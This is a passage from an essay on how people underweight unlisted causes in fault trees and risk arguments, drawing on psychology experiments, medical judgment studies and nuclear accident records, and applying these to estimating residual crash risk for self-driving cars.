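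Two more groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the categories shown probably did not cover all possibilities. If people allowed fully for the missing branches, the share given to "other" would grow by the full share that the first group had given to those branches.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share expected from the full tree |
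|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The first group, for example, gave the battery 43.2%, while the 93 students who saw the full tree gave it 26.4%.

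The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with only 16% for students with the same tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

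The expected shares are also judgements, because they come from the people who saw the full tree rather than from a count of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on the list, but not which answer is closer to the truth. Even the full-tree groups may have assigned too small a share to their own "other" category.

A second study gave the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely. This is more worrying for a safety argument, because the omissions lowered the estimate for the whole system.

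The students estimated a share of failures, like the earlier s, rather than R. To see roughly how much such an error could matter, suppose the listed causes produce 10 failures in a million trips. A developer who thinks that unlisted causes account for 14% of all failures will add 1.6 per million. If the right share is 46.8%, the correct addition is 8.8 per million, more than five times as much. That error is serious, but far smaller than the gap between an R of 10⁻⁸ and one of 10⁻⁴. The students were also judging a common and familiar kind of failure, so their answers are weak evidence of how people judge events with a probability of one in a billion.

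### Why unlisted causes get too little weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. The second was ambiguity about which category a cause belongs to, as when someone thinks of a corroded cable and counts it under "battery". The third was credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would make a low figure for "other" reasonable. The experiment identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates and found that ambiguity sometimes adds to the problem.

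Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the formula. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true, and not the alternative B, is

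P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If B is "anything else", it receives a fraction w of the support its members would have if they were listed separately. A person with w = 1 gives unlisted possibilities their full weight, and one with w = 0.5 gives them half.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. The same possibilities received a total of 69% on the long list, where they were split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% on the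 short list and 16% on the long one.

We can estimate w from these averages. The doctors with the long list gave 31% to gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy together and 69% to everything else. If we treat these figures as supports, the short list's 50% requires 69 × w to equal 31, so w is about 0.45. The same calculation for the fault trees gives 0.19 for both groups of students and 0.35 for the mechanics. These values are rough and probably a little too high, because the longer lists also contain an unspecified remainder that people may have discounted.

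The weight w also seems to depend on the evidence. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people to judge which of four social sciences a student was majoring in, given one course the student had taken. Each person estimated the probability of each subject separately, and all but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was atypical, such as physics. Strong evidence for the named possibility apparently made people think less carefully about the others. If engineers behave the same way, good test data on the listed modules could make them discount R more heavily.

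Credibility cannot explain all of these results. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years, and knew that colleagues were judging the others. They therefore had little reason to think an outcome likely just because they were asked about it, but the four average probabilities still added up to 164%. When the only possible outcomes were survival and death in hospital, the averages from two groups of medical students added up to 99%. So the excess does not come simply from people overestimating whatever outcome they are asked about.

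### Smaller effects and opposite results

The effect is weaker in some settings. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 people experienced in planning searches for missing persons. Planners divide the search area into segments, assign a probability to each, and reserve some probability for the "rest of the world" outside the area. Hill asked half the participants to consider five ways a lost hunter could have left the search area. Their average probability for the rest of the world rose from 19% to 22%. Among those who considered the segments inside the area instead, the average fell from 16% to 14%. The difference was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 people showed the effect.

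Even so, a low starting figure can delay a correction. Suppose a team searches the whole area with an 80% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and finds nobody. A planner who began with 17% for the rest of the world should now give it about 51%, but one who began with 5% should give it only 21% and might reasonably have the same woods searched again. According to Hill, searches most often run long because the person has left the area and the planners widen the search too late.

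Naming more possibilities can also make an event seem less likely. For example, students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" to be less likely than death from a natural cause. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. Support theory in its existing form could not explain this. Redden and Frederick (2011) found in the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking* that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They attribute this to longer descriptions being harder to process.

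These results contradict support theory's general rule that a more detailed description raises the estimate. They do not overturn the fault-tree result, in which whole branches were left out and most of their share went to the remaining branches. They also suggest that examples need to be chosen carefully. The 2016 paper's exploding tyre is an unusual way to crash, so a reader who thinks of R as exploding tyres "and the like" may judge it smaller than a reader who also thinks of construction zones and badly chosen braking rules.

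### The chance that a risk argument is wrong

A developer may have an argument that R is small, in which case someone has to judge whether the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with global catastrophes, such as the suggestion that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the law of total probability gives

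P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

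One objection is that a flaw in the argument could equally mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated probability is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that every argument could be flawed, so the problem never goes away. They agree, but note that two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one is on its own.

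"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument's soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. To show that errors are common, it cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures make a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw look optimistic, but many such errors would hardly change a conclusion. P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument is unsound, is usually even harder to estimate, and the paper gives a value only as an illustration.

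Personal confidence is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers were also overconfident when they predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

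*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the upper bound on its risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The bound is valid, because P(X | not A) cannot exceed 1, but very loose. In the example above, it would be about one in a thousand, while the estimate was one in a million.

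### How this differs from R

The formula resembles the split between W and not W, but P(not A) concerns a mistake in someone's reasoning about events on the road, and correcting that mistake does not make the car any safer. R concerns the events themselves, such as a car driving past a burning vehicle while every module works.

One of the paper's examples of a calculation error shows the difference. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If a driving system crashed because of such a mismatch, the crash would count towards R or the module sum, depending on the modules' stated jobs. If the mismatch were instead in the spreadsheet that calculates R, the car would drive exactly as before, but the safety argument would be unsound.

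The two probabilities also behave differently over many trips. Suppose a safety argument concludes that R is one in 100 million. A reviewer gives the argument a 1% chance of being flawed, and thinks that R would be one in 100,000 if it were. The reviewer's average is

0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

No fleet in this example fails at that rate. R is 10⁻⁸ on every kind of count if the argument is sound, and a thousand times higher if it is flawed.

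This makes testing more useful than it first appears. If the cars complete 300,000 trips with all modules working and no failure, the chance that the argument is flawed in this way drops from 1% to about 0.05%, and the average R to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. It would take about a thousand times as many trips to show by testing alone that R is at most 10⁻⁸. But most of the confidence comes from the reviewer's initial trust in the argument, as Littlewood and Strigini found for software. The test would also probably miss a smaller flaw, such as one that raised R to one in a million.

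### Reactor forecasts and the accident record

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where such forecasts can be compared with experience. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors worldwide have now operated for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate would imply about one core melt.

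The actual number depends on whether one counts accidents or damaged cores. Three accidents severely damaged reactor cores at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Fukushima involved three reactors, so the total is five cores.

| What one counts | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
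| Damaged cores worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Counting each damaged core separately overstates the number of independent events, because a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. One can also argue for leaving out Chernobyl, since the study examined American designs, or for adding smaller accidents such as the partial fuel melt at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

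All three rates are higher than the forecast, but they are only moderate evidence against it. If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents worldwide and about a 22% chance of at least one in the United States. The American record alone is therefore compatible with the study.

A clear excess also would not prove that the analysts had left out causes, because they might have listed the right causes and underestimated them. Slovic and colleagues report that a review committee wrote in 1978 that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", citing reasons that included inadequate data and poor statistics. The calculation can also be wrong. *Can We Trust PSA?* compares a standard method for calculating probabilities from fault trees with another and finds that the standard method gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

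Some accidents reveal gaps in what designers expected. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. At Three Mile Island, operators with inadequate training and a poorly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem. A fault tree can include both kinds of event only if the analyst thinks of them.

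In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls uncertainty about risks outside the model "completeness uncertainty". It distinguishes risks that analysts know about but have left out, such as a type of hazard beyond the study's scope, from risks that nobody has identified. Analysts can examine the known omissions separately or show that they are too small to matter. For unidentified risks, the Commission relies on safety margins and several layers of protection instead of a numerical estimate.

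Completeness uncertainty and R overlap but are not the same. If analysts forget that a pump can fail, their model is incomplete, but the failure belongs in the module sum if the pump has a stated job. Conversely, a burst tyre can stay in R even after engineers have listed it and measured how often it causes a crash.

### Judging R for a learned system

An engineer who judges R for a modular car is in much the same position as the people with the shortened fault tree, because the modules are listed with their test results and everything else falls under "other". The experiments are a good reason to distrust the 2016 paper's near-zero figure for "other", but they don't provide a better one, because w varied from 0.19 to 0.45 between groups and none of the groups was judging a learned system.

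Engineers have some advantages over the students. They can consult simulation results and accident reports, and the mechanics' answers suggest that expertise may help. But every week a mechanic sees cars that won't start, whereas a developer may never have seen the failures that make up R.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a car, engineers would replace "other" with entries such as tyre failures, unusual obstacles, conflicting tolerances between modules and overloaded remote staff, and estimate each one. A company could also repeat the fault-tree experiment on its own engineers by giving one team the full list and another a shortened one. If the second team's estimate for "other" was far below the first team's total for the same causes, the company would know that its engineers' estimates of R depended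 heavily on which causes were listed.
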